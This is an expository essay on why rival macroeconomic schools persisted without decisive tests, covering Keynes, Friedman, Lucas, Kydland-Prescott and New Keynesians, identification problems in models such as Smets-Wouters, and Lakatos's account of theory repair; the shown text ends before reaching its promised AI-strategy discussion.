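# Why rival macroeconomic schools persisted without decisive tests, and what that suggests for AI strategy

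## What the four schools claimed and when each rose

Macroeconomics is the study of an economy as a whole: how much it produces, how many people have work and how fast prices rise. Much of its history since the 1930s is an argument among four schools: Keynesian, monetarist, new classical (which includes the real-business-cycle theorists) and New Keynesian. A school is a group of researchers who share core assumptions, methods and policy conclusions over many years. The four schools explained recessions differently and recommended different responses. Although they used broadly the same national statistics, for decades the evidence seldom led any of them to abandon its position.

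Monetary policy is a central bank's control over interest rates and the quantity of money, and fiscal policy is a government's choice of taxes and spending. Much of the disagreement among the schools is about monetary non-neutrality, the claim that monetary policy changes output and employment as well as prices.

### Keynesian economics

The British economist John Maynard Keynes published *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* in 1936, during the Great Depression. Earlier economists had mostly expected prices and wages to fall in a slump until all goods were sold and everyone who wanted a job had one. Keynes argued that an economy could get stuck well short of that point. In his account, a recession starts with a fall in total spending, usually because firms lose confidence in future sales and cut investment. Spending falls further when people hold on to cash. If prices do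 not drop enough for firms to sell their goods, firms produce less and dismiss workers, who then have less to spend.

A government can replace the missing demand by spending more or taxing less. The effect multiplies, because one person's spending is another person's income. In the simplest version, if people spend a share *c* of every extra dollar they receive, a dollar of government spending eventually adds 1/(1 − *c*) dollars to total income, or $2.50 when *c* is 0.6. Keynes had come to doubt that a central bank could revive investment through interest rates alone, and he expected the state to take a larger role in organizing investment.

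Most economists learned this theory through a diagram that John Hicks published in 1937, later called IS-LM. Its horizontal axis shows output and its vertical axis shows the interest rate. The IS curve joins the points at which investment equals saving. It slopes downward because lower interest rates encourage investment, which raises output. The LM curve joins the points at which people want to hold exactly the money in circulation. It slopes upward because people need more money when output is higher, and competition for it raises interest rates. Where the curves cross, the markets for goods and money both balance. Extra government spending moves the IS curve to the right, and extra money moves the LM curve to the right. The slopes determine how much each policy changes output. If the LM curve is nearly flat, fiscal policy has a large effect and monetary policy has very little. If it is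 steep, the opposite is true. Two economists could therefore accept the same diagram and still disagree about policy.

By the mid-1950s most of the profession had accepted a synthesis of Keynes with the ordinary theory of markets, and researchers began to turn it into large statistical models. Edward Prescott, an American economist who later helped to overthrow this approach, described it in his Nobel lecture, *The Transformation of Macroeconomic Policy and Research* (2005). He recalls that a simple model had one equation each for consumption, investment and the demand for money, plus a Phillips curve. He adds that a young macroeconomist succeeded by getting an equation into one of the big models.

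The Phillips curve is a relation between inflation and unemployment, or another measure of slack in the economy. In 1958, A. W. Phillips found that British wages had risen faster in years of low unemployment between 1861 and 1957. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow applied the relation to the United States in 1960, and it soon became central to policy debate. A government could apparently lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. In Washington during the 1960s, changes in income tax rates became the main tool for managing demand, and monetary policy played a minor role. Supporters of this approach asked Congress, without success, to give the president standby power to change taxes temporarily.

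### Monetarism

*A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), by Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, followed the American money stock over almost a century and argued that large falls in it had caused the worst recessions. In their best-known case, the Great Depression, they blamed the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, for letting the money stock shrink by about a third between 1929 and 1933. Economists who took this view, called monetarists, thought that monetary policy was very powerful, and that fiscal policy was weak unless the central bank created money to pay for it.

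Monetarists thought monetary policy was powerful, but Friedman wanted the central bank to stop using it to steer the economy. *The Importance of Stable Money* presents his argument that a stabilizing action has to match the disturbance in both timing and size, and may make the swings larger if it misses on either. Friedman thought that monetary policy worked with long and variable lags, so a central bank responding to a recession could easily end up feeding a boom the following year. He preferred a rule under which the money supply grew at a fixed rate every year.

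His other major contribution was the presidential address that he gave to the American Economic Association in December 1967 and published the following March. In the summary of Conversable Economist's *Misconceptions about Milton Friedman's 1968 Presidential Address* (2018), Friedman held that a central bank could help or harm the economy in the short run but could affect only the price level in the long run. Unemployment tends to return to what he called its natural rate, which depends on supply and demand in the labor market. Edmund Phelps reached a similar view at about the same time. A common way to write it is

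π = πᵉ − *a*(*u* − *u*\*),

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, *u* is unemployment, *u*\* is its natural rate and *a* is a positive number. Unemployment can stay below *u*\* only while inflation runs above what people expect. Since expectations catch up, a government that insists on the lower unemployment has to keep raising inflation, and the menu disappears.

Economists still argue over this address. Mankiw and Reis (2018), in *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought*, call its role "outsized" for a work of 17 pages. *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address* argues, against the usual reading, that Friedman had little interest in attacking the Phillips curve and was making a case for rules over discretion. Farmer, in *The Role of Financial Policy*, credits that case with thirty years of low and stable inflation from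 1979, though he rejects Friedman's belief that market economies stabilize themselves. This seems generous, because most central banks had stopped targeting fixed money growth long before those thirty years were up. Strict monetarism was most influential from the late 1960s to the early 1980s.

### New classical and real-business-cycle economics

Friedman assumed that people adjust their expectations of inflation gradually. The American economist Robert Lucas asked what would happen if they used their information well from the start. He adopted John Muth's 1961 assumption of rational expectations, which holds that people forecast as well as the model itself could with the information they have. They still make mistakes, but the mistakes don't follow a pattern they could have spotted.

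Lucas built the idea into a theory of the business cycle in a 1972 article, "Expectations and the Neutrality of Money." A seller who sees the price of her product rise can't tell whether demand for it has grown, in which case she should produce more, or all prices are rising, in which case she should do nothing. She compromises by producing a little more. Unexpectedly fast money growth therefore raises output across the economy, and unexpectedly slow growth causes a recession. Money growth that everyone foresees changes only prices.

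The same reasoning led Lucas to what economists now call the Lucas critique. The equations in a large Keynesian model summarize how households and firms behave. Their behavior depends on their expectations, which depend in part on how the government conducts policy. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (presented in 1973 and published in 1976) argued that a change of policy will therefore change the equations, so a model fitted to data from the old policy gives the wrong answer about the new one.

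The Phillips curve is an example. Suppose output rises above its trend by half a percent for every percentage point of inflation that people did not expect. For many years inflation varies randomly around 2 percent, and people sensibly expect 2 percent. In a year when inflation is 4 percent, output is 1 percent above trend. A statistician who plots all these years will find a reliable line linking higher inflation to higher output. The government concludes from this line that 6 percent inflation every year would keep output 2 percent above trend, and adopts it as policy. Once people expect 6 percent, inflation no longer surprises them and output returns to trend. The statistician measured the old relation correctly, but it held only because nobody had tried to exploit it.

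Lucas showed that the slope of the line can change too. When policy makes the general price level more erratic, sellers learn to discount a rise in their own price, and output responds less to each surprise. The errors could be large. He considered a tax credit for business investment that is off for five years on average and then on for one. Firms that understand the pattern will hurry to invest while the credit lasts. In his rough calculation, the credit raised the capital they wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, though he added that more realistic lags would probably shrink the figure.

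Lucas praised the big models' short-term forecasts, but said that their success was no evidence about what a new policy would do. He also argued that economists could scientifically evaluate only policy rules, since nobody can work out how people will respond to a policy they can't anticipate. He did not claim that fixed rules always beat discretion.

In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a stronger argument for rules in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They concluded that discretion fails to give the best result even when policymakers have agreed aims and know exactly what their actions will do. For example, a central bank might promise low inflation. Once workers and firms have set wages based on that promise, a little extra inflation would raise employment, so the bank is tempted to break its word. Workers and firms expect this and set higher wages, so the country gets higher inflation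 with no gain in employment.

Five years later, the same two economists proposed an entirely different account of recessions. In *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, Kydland and Prescott (1982) took a standard model of long-run growth, added the assumption that new capital takes more than one period to build, and fitted it to quarterly postwar American data. The model was driven by technology shocks and did not require monetary surprises. A shock is a change in the economy that a model takes as given and does not explain. People work more when productivity is unusually high, because work pays well, and they work and invest less when it is low. A recession in a real-business-cycle model is thus the sum of sensible responses to bad luck. In *Theory Ahead of Business Cycle Measurement*, Prescott (1986) argued that, given how willing people are to shift work over time, it would be puzzling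 if output and employment did not fluctuate. He wrote that the result surprised him because he had been sure that payments and credit would have to play some role in the model.

In his Nobel lecture, Prescott called attempts to stabilize the economy "counterproductive," because market responses to both good and bad shocks are already optimal. Real-business-cycle theory does allow fiscal policy to matter, however. Kydland and Prescott's 1980 essay *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations* found that fiscal rules which change the relative prices facing firms and households can enlarge or smooth the cycle. The Minneapolis Fed's *Real Business Cycles* estimates that the theory leaves about 30 percent of American output fluctuations unexplained, and questions the common inference that countercyclical policy is unnecessary. Lucas's version of new classical economics was most influential in the 1970s,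 and the real-business-cycle version from the early 1980s to the early 1990s.

### New Keynesian economics

The New Keynesians accepted rational expectations but tried to show that monetary policy and demand could still matter. They relied mainly on nominal rigidity, the slow adjustment of prices or wages stated in money. John Taylor's 1980 article on staggered contracts is an early example. If unions and employers fix wages for a year, and different groups sign in different months, most wages are already set when the central bank tightens policy. Each group that signs a new contract bases its wage partly on what the others are still earning. Wages therefore fall slowly even though everyone understands the policy, and employment falls in the meantime.

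Guillermo Calvo offered a more convenient version in 1983, in which each firm can reset its price only at random intervals. Gregory Mankiw argued in 1985 that even a small cost of changing prices is enough to stop firms from cutting them when demand falls, because a firm near its best price loses very little by waiting. If many firms wait, the loss to the economy can be large.

New Keynesians are closer to Friedman on policy than their name suggests. In TheMoneyIllusion's *Be careful what you link to*, the economist Scott Sumner paraphrases an essay in which Mankiw advises governments to follow a rule, leave stabilization to monetary policy and perhaps drop the word "Keynesian". Sumner is sympathetic to monetarism, and he meant his summary to score a point against Paul Krugman. But New Keynesians do usually recommend an interest-rate rule. Taylor's 1993 version has the central bank raise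 its rate by one and a half percentage points for each extra point of inflation, and by half a point for each percent that output rises above its potential.

Starting in the 1990s, New Keynesians added sticky prices to the kind of model Kydland and Prescott had built, as part of that decade's merger of the two schools. The result is a DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) model, which derives the whole economy's path from the choices of optimizing households and firms hit by random shocks. Frank Smets and Raf Wouters estimated an influential DSGE model for the euro area in 2003, and many central banks now maintain one.

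### The schools side by side

| School | Cause of recessions | Power of monetary and fiscal policy | Preferred policy | Founding texts | Greatest influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keynesian | A fall in total spending, often led by investment | Fiscal strong; monetary weaker, above all in a deep slump | Adjust taxes and spending to offset swings in demand | Keynes (1936); Hicks (1937); the large models of the 1960s | 1940s to early 1970s |
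| Monetarist | A fall in the growth of money, usually through central-bank error | Monetary strong in the short run, but only on prices in the long run; fiscal weak | Steady money growth under a fixed rule | Friedman and Schwartz (1963); Friedman (1968) | Late 1960s to early 1980s |
| New classical and real-business-cycle | Monetary surprises (Lucas); technology shocks (Kydland and Prescott) | Monetary works only by surprise, or hardly at all; fiscal works through incentives | Stable, announced rules; no attempt to smooth the cycle | Lucas (1972); Lucas (1976); Prescott and Kydland (1982) | 1970s to early 1990s |
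| New Keynesian | Falls in demand and other shocks, made worse by sticky prices and wages | Monetary strong in the short run; fiscal secondary in normal times | An interest-rate rule that responds to inflation and slack | Taylor (1980); Calvo (1983); Mankiw (1985); Smets and Wouters (2003) | 1990s onward |

The table makes the schools look more uniform than they were. Its new classical row contains two incompatible theories of recessions. The "Keynesian" label covers much that Keynes never wrote. Meltzer (1981), in *Keynes's General Theory*, points out that *The General Theory* contains little about tax cuts or carefully timed changes in government spending, the policies most people associate with Keynes. Some of Keynes's followers rejected the IS-LM synthesis as a misreading of him, and their successors, the post-Keynesians, still do.

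Economists also moved between schools. Prescott wrote his dissertation within the older tradition of large equation systems, and as late as 1969 he and Lucas were looking for a better investment equation of the kind those systems used. The dates mark each school's years of greatest influence, and the schools overlapped for long stretches. Uneasy Money's *The Standard Narrative on the History of Macroeconomics* (2017) criticizes the textbook sequence in which each school improves on the last and its predecessors accept the correction.

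### What a decisive test would require

A decisive test between two schools must meet three conditions. The schools must make different predictions about something economists can observe. An event must then occur that distinguishes between those predictions, without another large change at the same time that could explain the outcome. And both sides must agree beforehand how they will interpret the result, including which assumptions they will not revise afterwards.

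Friedman and Phelps claimed, in their theory of the natural rate, that permanently higher inflation would leave average unemployment unchanged. By the early 1970s economists had tested this claim with most of the major statistical models, and it failed every time. Lucas dismissed these tests as "beside the point," and he was right to if his own theory was correct. In the example above, the years of 2 percent inflation produce the same upward-sloping line whether the trade-off is permanent or vanishes as soon as people expect higher inflation. Simulating a model fitted to those years only repeats the assumption that the line will not move. The two views make different predictions only about a lasting rise in inflation, which the earlier data did not contain.

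The 1970s provided one, along with stagflation, the combination of high inflation and high unemployment. Robert Hall and Sargent (2017) report in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address* that economists had at first allowed expected inflation to shift the Phillips curve by less than the full amount. The experience of the decade and the theory of rational expectations persuaded them of Friedman's view that the curve shifts one for one with expected inflation. This was about as close as macroeconomics came to a decisive result in those years, and it concerned only one proposition. Hall and Sargent also say the profession accepted a broader claim, that the central bank's rule has no effect on real outcomes. In New Keynesian models with sticky prices, however, the rule affects how much output fluctuates. A Keynesian could add expected inflation to the Phillips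 curve, accept Friedman's view of the long run, and still recommend action against recessions, and no one had settled in advance whether that would count as a defeat.

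## Why rival models can fit the same data

Economists can seldom run experiments on a whole economy, so they rely mostly on observation. They can see what people earned last year and how many hours they worked, but they need assumptions as well as data to work out how many hours employers would have wanted at a higher wage. A causal parameter is identified when the data and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. When a parameter isn't identified, more data of the same kind won't settle its value, and two schools can fit the same figures equally well while giving opposite advice.

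### One scatter of wages and hours

The economist Paul Romer (2016), in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*, explains the problem with an invented labor market. He wanted to find the elasticity of labor demand, the percentage by which employers cut hours when the wage rises by 1 percent. He wrote down a demand curve and a supply curve, added random shocks to both, and generated a scatter of wages and hours. Each point is where the two curves crossed, and because both curves kept shifting, the points trace out neither. When Romer tried to recover the curves from the scatter with a statistical package, it returned an error.

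Romer then imposed a vertical supply curve, meaning that people work the same hours whatever the wage. This time the software package produced an estimate of the demand elasticity. When he instead required the supply curve to pass through the origin, he got a different elasticity from the same data. At least one of these restrictions is false, but the data don't show which. Romer calls such inputs "facts with unknown truth value."

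A small calculation shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose that wages and hours, both in logarithms, vary by the same amount and have a correlation of −0.5, and that the shocks to supply are unrelated to the shocks to demand. If the elasticity of supply is *d*, the only demand elasticity that fits the scatter is

(1 + 0.5*d*) / (*d* + 0.5).

With a vertical supply curve, *d* is 0 and the demand elasticity is 2. Suppose the typical wage is $20 an hour and the typical week is 20 hours. A line from the origin through that point has a slope of 1, so *d* is 1 and the demand elasticity is also 1. A government that wants to know how many hours of work a payroll tax will eliminate gets two answers, one twice the size of the other. The origin restriction also depends on the units. If the economist measures wages in cents instead of dollars, the origin moves and the elasticity is about 1.3.

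A restriction of this kind decided an early round of the dispute over Friedman's natural rate. Thomas Sargent's *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* describes the test that Robert Solow and James Tobin independently devised in 1967. They made unemployment depend on unexpected inflation and, separately, on expected inflation. If Friedman was right, the coefficient on expected inflation should be zero. Nobody could observe expected inflation, so they assumed that people forecast inflation as a weighted sum of its past values. This left one more unknown than the data could determine, so Solow and Tobin also assumed that the weights add up to one. They reasoned that if inflation jumped from zero to 1 percent and stayed there permanently, people would eventually expect 1 percent.

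Sargent objected that inflation had never behaved like that. Suppose instead that inflation tends to be 0.3 times what it was the year before, that people know this, and that Friedman's theory is true. Suppose also that each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point. In the data, unemployment will fall by one point for each point of current inflation and rise by 0.3 points for each point of last year's. An economist who insists that the weight on last year's inflation is one, when it is 0.3, will calculate a coefficient of −0.7 on expected inflation and reject Friedman's theory even though it is true.

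Solow concluded in 1970 that Friedman's idea got "essentially no support from the data." Robert Gordon, who ran the same kind of test, found the coefficient moving toward zero as he added more recent years. When Sargent inferred expectations from how inflation had behaved, he could not reject the natural rate hypothesis for price inflation, though his results for wages and the money supply were ambiguous. He did not think these results were strong enough to overrule "the prejudices of either a true believer or a strong doubter."

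### Two theories with one history

Sargent (1976) then found a deeper obstacle. In *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, he showed that as long as policy follows a single rule, natural-rate theories and their Keynesian rivals can be observationally equivalent, meaning they imply exactly the same pattern in the available data.

Let y(t) be output in period t and m(t) the money supply, both measured as percentages above or below trend. Theory A follows Lucas, and in it only unexpected money affects output:

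y(t) = 0.8y(t−1) + [m(t) − expected m(t)].

The central bank sets money by the rule

m(t) = 0.5m(t−1) + e(t),

where e(t) is a random part that nobody can predict. People who know the rule expect money to be 0.5m(t−1). Substituting this into theory A gives

y(t) = 0.8y(t−1) + m(t) − 0.5m(t−1).

Theory B leaves expectations out. Output responds directly to current and past money, with the coefficients from the last equation. Given the same history of money, the two theories produce the same output in every period. Adding an identical random disturbance to both would not make them distinguishable, and neither would another century of data.

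The two theories lead to very different advice. Suppose output was 5 percent below trend last period and, without intervention, will be 4 percent below trend this period. An adviser who believes theory B tells the central bank to return output to trend immediately by adding 4 percent more money than usual, and to do the same in every slump. An adviser who believes theory A replies that people will expect the extra money, so output will stay 4 percent below trend under any predictable rule.

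A change in the central bank's rule can distinguish the theories, because the 0.5 in the output equation has a different source in each. In theory A it is there only because people use it to forecast money, while in theory B it is a fixed feature of the economy. Suppose the central bank lets money return to trend more slowly by raising the coefficient in its rule from 0.5 to 0.9.

| | Output equation under the old rule (0.5) | Output equation under the new rule (0.9) |
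|---|---|---|
| Theory A | y(t) = 0.8y(t−1) + m(t) − 0.5m(t−1) | y(t) = 0.8y(t−1) + m(t) − 0.9m(t−1) |
| Theory B | y(t) = 0.8y(t−1) + m(t) − 0.5m(t−1) | y(t) = 0.8y(t−1) + m(t) − 0.5m(t−1) |

If money was 10 percent above trend last period, the old rule sets it 5 percent above trend this period, and in both theories it adds nothing to output. The new rule sets it 9 percent above trend, which still adds nothing in theory A but adds 4 percent to output in theory B. This comparison assumes that people learn the new rule quickly. While they are still learning it, theory A implies a coefficient between 0.5 and 0.9, and both sides could claim that an estimate of 0.7 supports their theory.

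Sargent and Salih Neftci looked for such a break in postwar American data and found that the rule for money had changed in 1965. They then tested whether equations like those of the two theories had stayed the same across the break. At the usual threshold of 0.05, they could reject stability for the equation like theory B's (p = 0.002) but not for the one like theory A's (p = 0.062). This is weak support for theory A, since a slightly looser threshold would have rejected stability for both. Sargent himself called the evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular."

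The equivalence also depends on how freely each side specifies its theory. The version of theory A above requires the coefficient on last period's money to be exactly −0.5 times the coefficient on current money. If the data showed a ratio of −0.2, they would refute this version even without a change of policy. But a supporter could restore the perfect fit by letting surprises from earlier periods affect output too, as Sargent's general proof does. Bennett McCallum disputed the result in *On the observational inequivalence of classical and Keynesian models* (1979), and Sargent replied in the same issue of the journal.

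### Sims and the "incredible" restrictions

The large Keynesian models needed far more restrictions than a model of a single labor market does. Their builders usually imposed these restrictions by leaving variables out of equations. An economist studying coffee, for example, might leave frost in Brazil out of the demand equation, assuming that it affects how much growers supply but not how much people want to drink. After a frost, the supply curve shifts but the demand curve does not, so the changes in price and quantity trace out the demand curve.

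Christopher Sims attacked this practice in "Macroeconomics and Reality" (1980). He called the restrictions "incredible," meaning that nobody really believed them. Modelers had left variables out to get an estimate, often without a theory or evidence that the variables had no effect.

Expectations make it even harder to separate supply from demand. Coffee buyers who read about the frost will expect higher prices and stock up now, so the frost shifts demand as well. Anything that helps people forecast a price can affect what they do today, which leaves few variables an economist can safely exclude. Sims wrote, in a line Romer quotes, that "rational expectations is more deeply subversive of identification than has yet been recognized."

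Lucas and Sargent had been more hopeful a year earlier. They agreed that the Keynesian restrictions were not credible, but thought rational expectations would supply better ones. In theory A, for example, the same number, 0.5, has to appear in both the policy rule and the output equation, and a link like that can help identify a model. But Sargent's own result shows that such a link is not always enough, because theory B fits the linked equations just as well.

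Sims proposed to start from a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the past values of all of them. Such a system can forecast without any of the restrictions he objected to. But it can't by itself show the effect of the central bank raising interest rates, because unexpected movements in rates mix the bank's own decisions with its reactions to other news. To study the effects of policy, economists have to add restrictions of their own that separate the two.

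### Romer's count for the Smets-Wouters model

By the 2000s the leading models looked very different from the ones Sims had criticized. In 2007 Smets and Wouters published an American version of their DSGE model, which explains seven series: output, consumption, investment, hours worked, wages, inflation and the central bank's interest rate. *The Smets-Wouters Model* (Whelan, 2016) lists what the model adds to simpler real-business-cycle and New Keynesian ones. Households are slow to change their habits, firms pay a cost to alter their investment plans, and some prices and wages follow past inflation. Many of these features make the variables respond more slowly and for longer, as they do in real data. The model also includes several shocks that persist from one quarter to the next.

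Romer argues that models like this one face the old problem in a worse form. He writes a general linear system as

x = Sx + c + ε,

where x is a list of *m* variables, S holds the effects of the variables on one another, c is a list of constants and ε is a list of random errors. No variable affects itself directly, so S contains *m*(*m* − 1) unknown numbers. The constants add *m* more, which makes *m*² in all. The average values of the variables supply only *m* equations. For the seven variables of the Smets-Wouters model there are 49 parameters and 7 equations, so the modeler has to supply 42 values from somewhere else.

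If expectations also affect behavior, every variable can depend on the expected value of every other variable and of itself. That adds another 49 parameters but no new equations, so the number of values that must come from outside the data rises to 91. As long as the economy stays under one policy, expected values in this system never change. Their effects therefore merge with the constants, and no amount of data can separate the two.

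The count rests on three assumptions. Romer assumes that the errors in one period are independent of those in the next, that no variable depends on past values, and that errors in different equations can be correlated in any way, since something he has left out might affect several variables at once. Seven variables have 28 variances and covariances, from which an economist could normally learn a lot about how the variables are related. But if the errors can be correlated in any way, they have 28 unknown variances and covariances of their own, and estimating them takes all of that information.

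The Smets-Wouters model makes nearly the opposite assumptions. It contains many lags, and it assumes that shocks persist and that most of them are unrelated to one another. A defender can point out that lags are useful, because the relation between this quarter's seven variables and last quarter's supplies another 49 covariances. Smets and Wouters also didn't have to choose the 98 coefficients one by one, because a much shorter list of numbers describing tastes, technology, policy and the shocks determines them all. They estimated 36 of these numbers and fixed another five in advance. So 42 and 91 measure how much the averages leave undetermined in a linear system with no theory behind it, not how many numbers Smets and Wouters made up.

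This reply seems right about the arithmetic, but it works only if the theory that shortens the list is true. Romer has a better argument on that point. He returns to his labor market and derives the supply curve from a household that dislikes work. The strength of that dislike varies at random, and he assumes that its logarithm averages zero. A few lines of algebra then give a supply curve that passes through the origin. This is the restriction that looked arbitrary earlier, but now it appears to follow from the theory. A critic would have to trace it to an assumption about the average of something that nobody can measure. Romer credits the older Keynesians with at least stating their assumptions openly.

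Narayana Kocherlakota, a former president of the Minneapolis Fed, largely accepted this criticism, though not Romer's claim that deference to a few leaders was to blame. In *Thoughts on "The Trouble with Macroeconomics"* (2016), he wrote that most models assume rational expectations and simple forms of competition, and that both assumptions change the estimated effect of monetary policy. Economists had adopted them thirty or forty years earlier, mainly through theoretical introspection. He also warned younger colleagues that detailed data on individuals would not solve the problem, because a modeler still has to decide how those individuals form expectations and interact.

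### How a prior can decide an estimate

Smets and Wouters used Bayesian methods to estimate their model. In this approach, researchers start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values of a parameter they find plausible before looking at the data. They then combine it with the likelihood, which measures how well each value fits the data, to get a posterior distribution. The likelihood mostly determines the posterior when the data are informative, but when many values of a parameter fit equally well, its posterior is the same as its prior.

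Romer noted that the manual for Dynare, the software that Smets and Wouters used, lists among the advantages of Bayesian methods that priors help to identify parameters. With priors, the software returns an estimate where it would otherwise have returned an error.

Suppose two economists study the labor market above with so much data that sampling error no longer matters, and neither has any prior view about labor demand. The first is 95 percent sure that the supply curve crosses the axis between −0.2 and 0.2, so her posterior for the demand elasticity runs from about 0.98 to 1.02. The second is equally sure that it crosses between 2.8 and 3.2, which makes supply nearly vertical, so his posterior runs from about 1.8 to 2.2. All of the disagreement comes from their priors about supply, which neither set out to study. Yet each can truthfully report a vague prior for the demand elasticity and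 a precise posterior, so a reader would naturally but wrongly assume that the data had supplied the precision.

In a passage from "Back to Square One" (2009), quoted in *The new heavyweight macro critics* (2016), Fabio Canova and Luca Sala report that several kinds of identification problems are widespread in DSGE models. Sometimes different models imply the same data. Sometimes economists can estimate a combination of two parameters but neither one separately. In other cases a parameter has a single best value, but values far from it fit almost as well. Canova and Sala blame the complicated relationship between a model's basic parameters and the behavior economists observe, and warn that careless use of priors "may hide identification pathologies."

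According to Romer, Iskrev (2010) and Komunjer and Ng (2011) found that the Smets-Wouters model is not identified without information from the priors. These findings are harder to dismiss than Romer's own count, because both papers worked with the dynamics of the actual model. Onatski and Williams (2010) used different priors in the earlier European version and got different estimates of its parameters.

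One source of the trouble is easy to see in the model's Phillips curve. Each quarter a share *s* of firms can't reset their prices. Firms that can do so may still hesitate to move far from what their competitors charge, and *r* measures how strongly they hesitate. If one ignores discounting and the habit of raising prices in line with past inflation, the response of inflation to firms' costs is

(1 − *s*)² / [*s*(1 + *r*)].

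If *s* is 0.75 and *r* is 0, prices last a year on average and the response is about 0.083. If *s* is 0.5 and *r* is 5, prices last six months on average and the response is exactly the same. Data on inflation and costs can show the response, but not which of the two economies produced it. Smets and Wouters dealt with this by fixing the main parameter behind *r* in advance, so their estimate of how long prices last depends on that choice.

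This is not improper in itself. An economist can look up how often shops change their prices and use the answer as a prior, which is the kind of outside information that Romer says a model needs. Priors also usually appear in a table where readers can check them, unlike assumptions buried in a derivation. The danger is tight priors without good evidence behind them. Olivier Blanchard, who is generally sympathetic to New Keynesian models, judged in 2016 that the justification for tight priors was in many cases "weak at best."

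Economists can also test how much the data contribute by generating artificial data from a model and trying to recover the parameters they put in. Adolfson and Linde (2016), at the Swedish central bank, ran this test on a New Keynesian model using maximum likelihood, which uses no priors. They found that the data revealed more about some parameters than others, and that the estimation was less likely to settle on an answer when it started far from the true values. This supports a limited defense of such models, which is that some of their estimates deserve more trust than others.

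McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, reached a much harsher verdict on the Smets-Wouters model. They simulated data from the model and then estimated it on that data, so the model was true by construction. Even with centuries of simulated data, the estimates were poor. They also randomly swapped the actual data series, so that hours worked might be labeled as inflation, for example. The model's fit often got only slightly worse, and in many cases it improved. Because the model can fit mislabeled data this well, its fit to correctly labeled data gives it little support.

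### Rival explanations inside one model

A DSGE model can hold so many shocks and frictions that disputes between schools can continue inside it. Chatelain and Ralf (2017) argue in *Publish and Perish* that economists can't settle a controversy over a parameter when the data do not identify it. One of their examples is the persistence of inflation. In the simplest version, inflation this quarter is 0.8 times last quarter's plus a random change. This may be because firms raise prices in line with past inflation, or because the disturbances that push prices up happen to fade at the same rate. Both explanations produce the same series. Under the first, past inflation makes a disinflation slow and painful, while under the second, past inflation does not affect future inflation, and a credible central bank might bring inflation down with little economic pain.

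A similar problem affects what the Smets-Wouters model implies about monetary policy. Smets and Wouters found that monetary policy shocks explained only a small part of the movements in output and inflation. Romer considers this absurd, given the deep recessions that followed when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates after 1979. But a monetary shock in the model is only a departure from the central bank's usual rule. *Paul Romer on the identification crisis* (2016), a post on Sumner's blog, points out that a bank that followed its rule perfectly would produce no shocks, even if the rule was terrible. Smets and Wouters's finding is therefore compatible with very powerful monetary policy and doesn't refute monetarism.

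In at least one case, new data helped. The model attributed much of the movement in wages and inflation to shocks in the markups that workers and firms charge. Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan objected in 2009 that these shocks were implausibly large, and that a rise in workers' markups looks the same in data on wages and hours as a fall in people's willingness to work. If workers are using their bargaining power to raise wages, employment is too low and the central bank may have reason to act, whereas there is nothing to correct if people simply want more free time. Galí, Smets and Wouters (2011) added data on unemployment, which rises when workers' markups rise but not when people become less willing to work, because people who don't want a job don't count as unemployed. With shocks to people's willingness to work included, the markup shocks became much smaller.

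## How schools revised their models after failed predictions

Keynesians, monetarists and New Keynesians all made predictions that failed. They usually responded by changing part of their model and keeping the rest, as scientists in most fields do. Some of these changes taught economists something about the economy, while others mainly protected the model from the evidence. It was often hard to tell at the time which kind a change was.

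### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that nobody can test a hypothesis in physics by itself. To derive a prediction from it, a physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions, which lie outside the theory's core and which the physicist can change when the prediction fails. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended this point to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

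The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example from astronomy. Uranus did not follow the orbit Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, dropped the assumption that the sun had only seven planets, and calculated where an eighth would have to be. This led them to Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, so they proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and nobody explained Mercury's orbit satisfactorily until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

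The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell a good repair from a bad one. In his account, a series of theories shares a "hard core" of claims that researchers refuse to give up. When a prediction fails, they instead adjust a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around the core. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, called a series progressive if each new version predicts some unexpected fact and at least some of these predictions come true. Otherwise, the series is degenerating. The Neptune repair passes this test, but the Vulcan repair fails it because its new prediction was false.

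The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that Lakatos originally counted a prediction as new only if no rival theory had also made it. By that standard, a school gets no credit for copying a rival's success. Lakatos also accepted that a degenerating series of theories can recover, and he set no deadline for the recovery. His test can therefore show that a repair has worked, but it can rarely rule out that an unsuccessful repair will work later.

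### Stagflation and the Phillips curve

The core claim of Keynesian economics was that too little spending causes unemployment and that governments can correct it. The Phillips curve connected this claim to inflation. Lucas and Sargent (1979) wrote in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* that the models of the late 1960s predicted the United States could hold unemployment at 4 percent if it accepted 4 percent annual inflation. In 1969 unemployment averaged 3.5 percent and consumer prices rose by 5.5 percent. In 1975 unemployment averaged 8.5 percent and prices rose by 9.1 percent.

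Friedman and Phelps had predicted that the trade-off would disappear. Cochrane (2018), in *Friedman 1968 at 50*, notes that only inflation rose until about 1970, and that inflation and unemployment then rose together. This roughly matches the order in Friedman's address, where unemployment returns to its natural rate only once expectations catch up. Friedman was vague about the timing, guessing that the first effects would last two to five years and that full adjustment would take a couple of decades. Still, his prediction was risky, contradicted the leading models, and came true within a few years, so it fits Lakatos's idea of progress better than most episodes in macroeconomics do.

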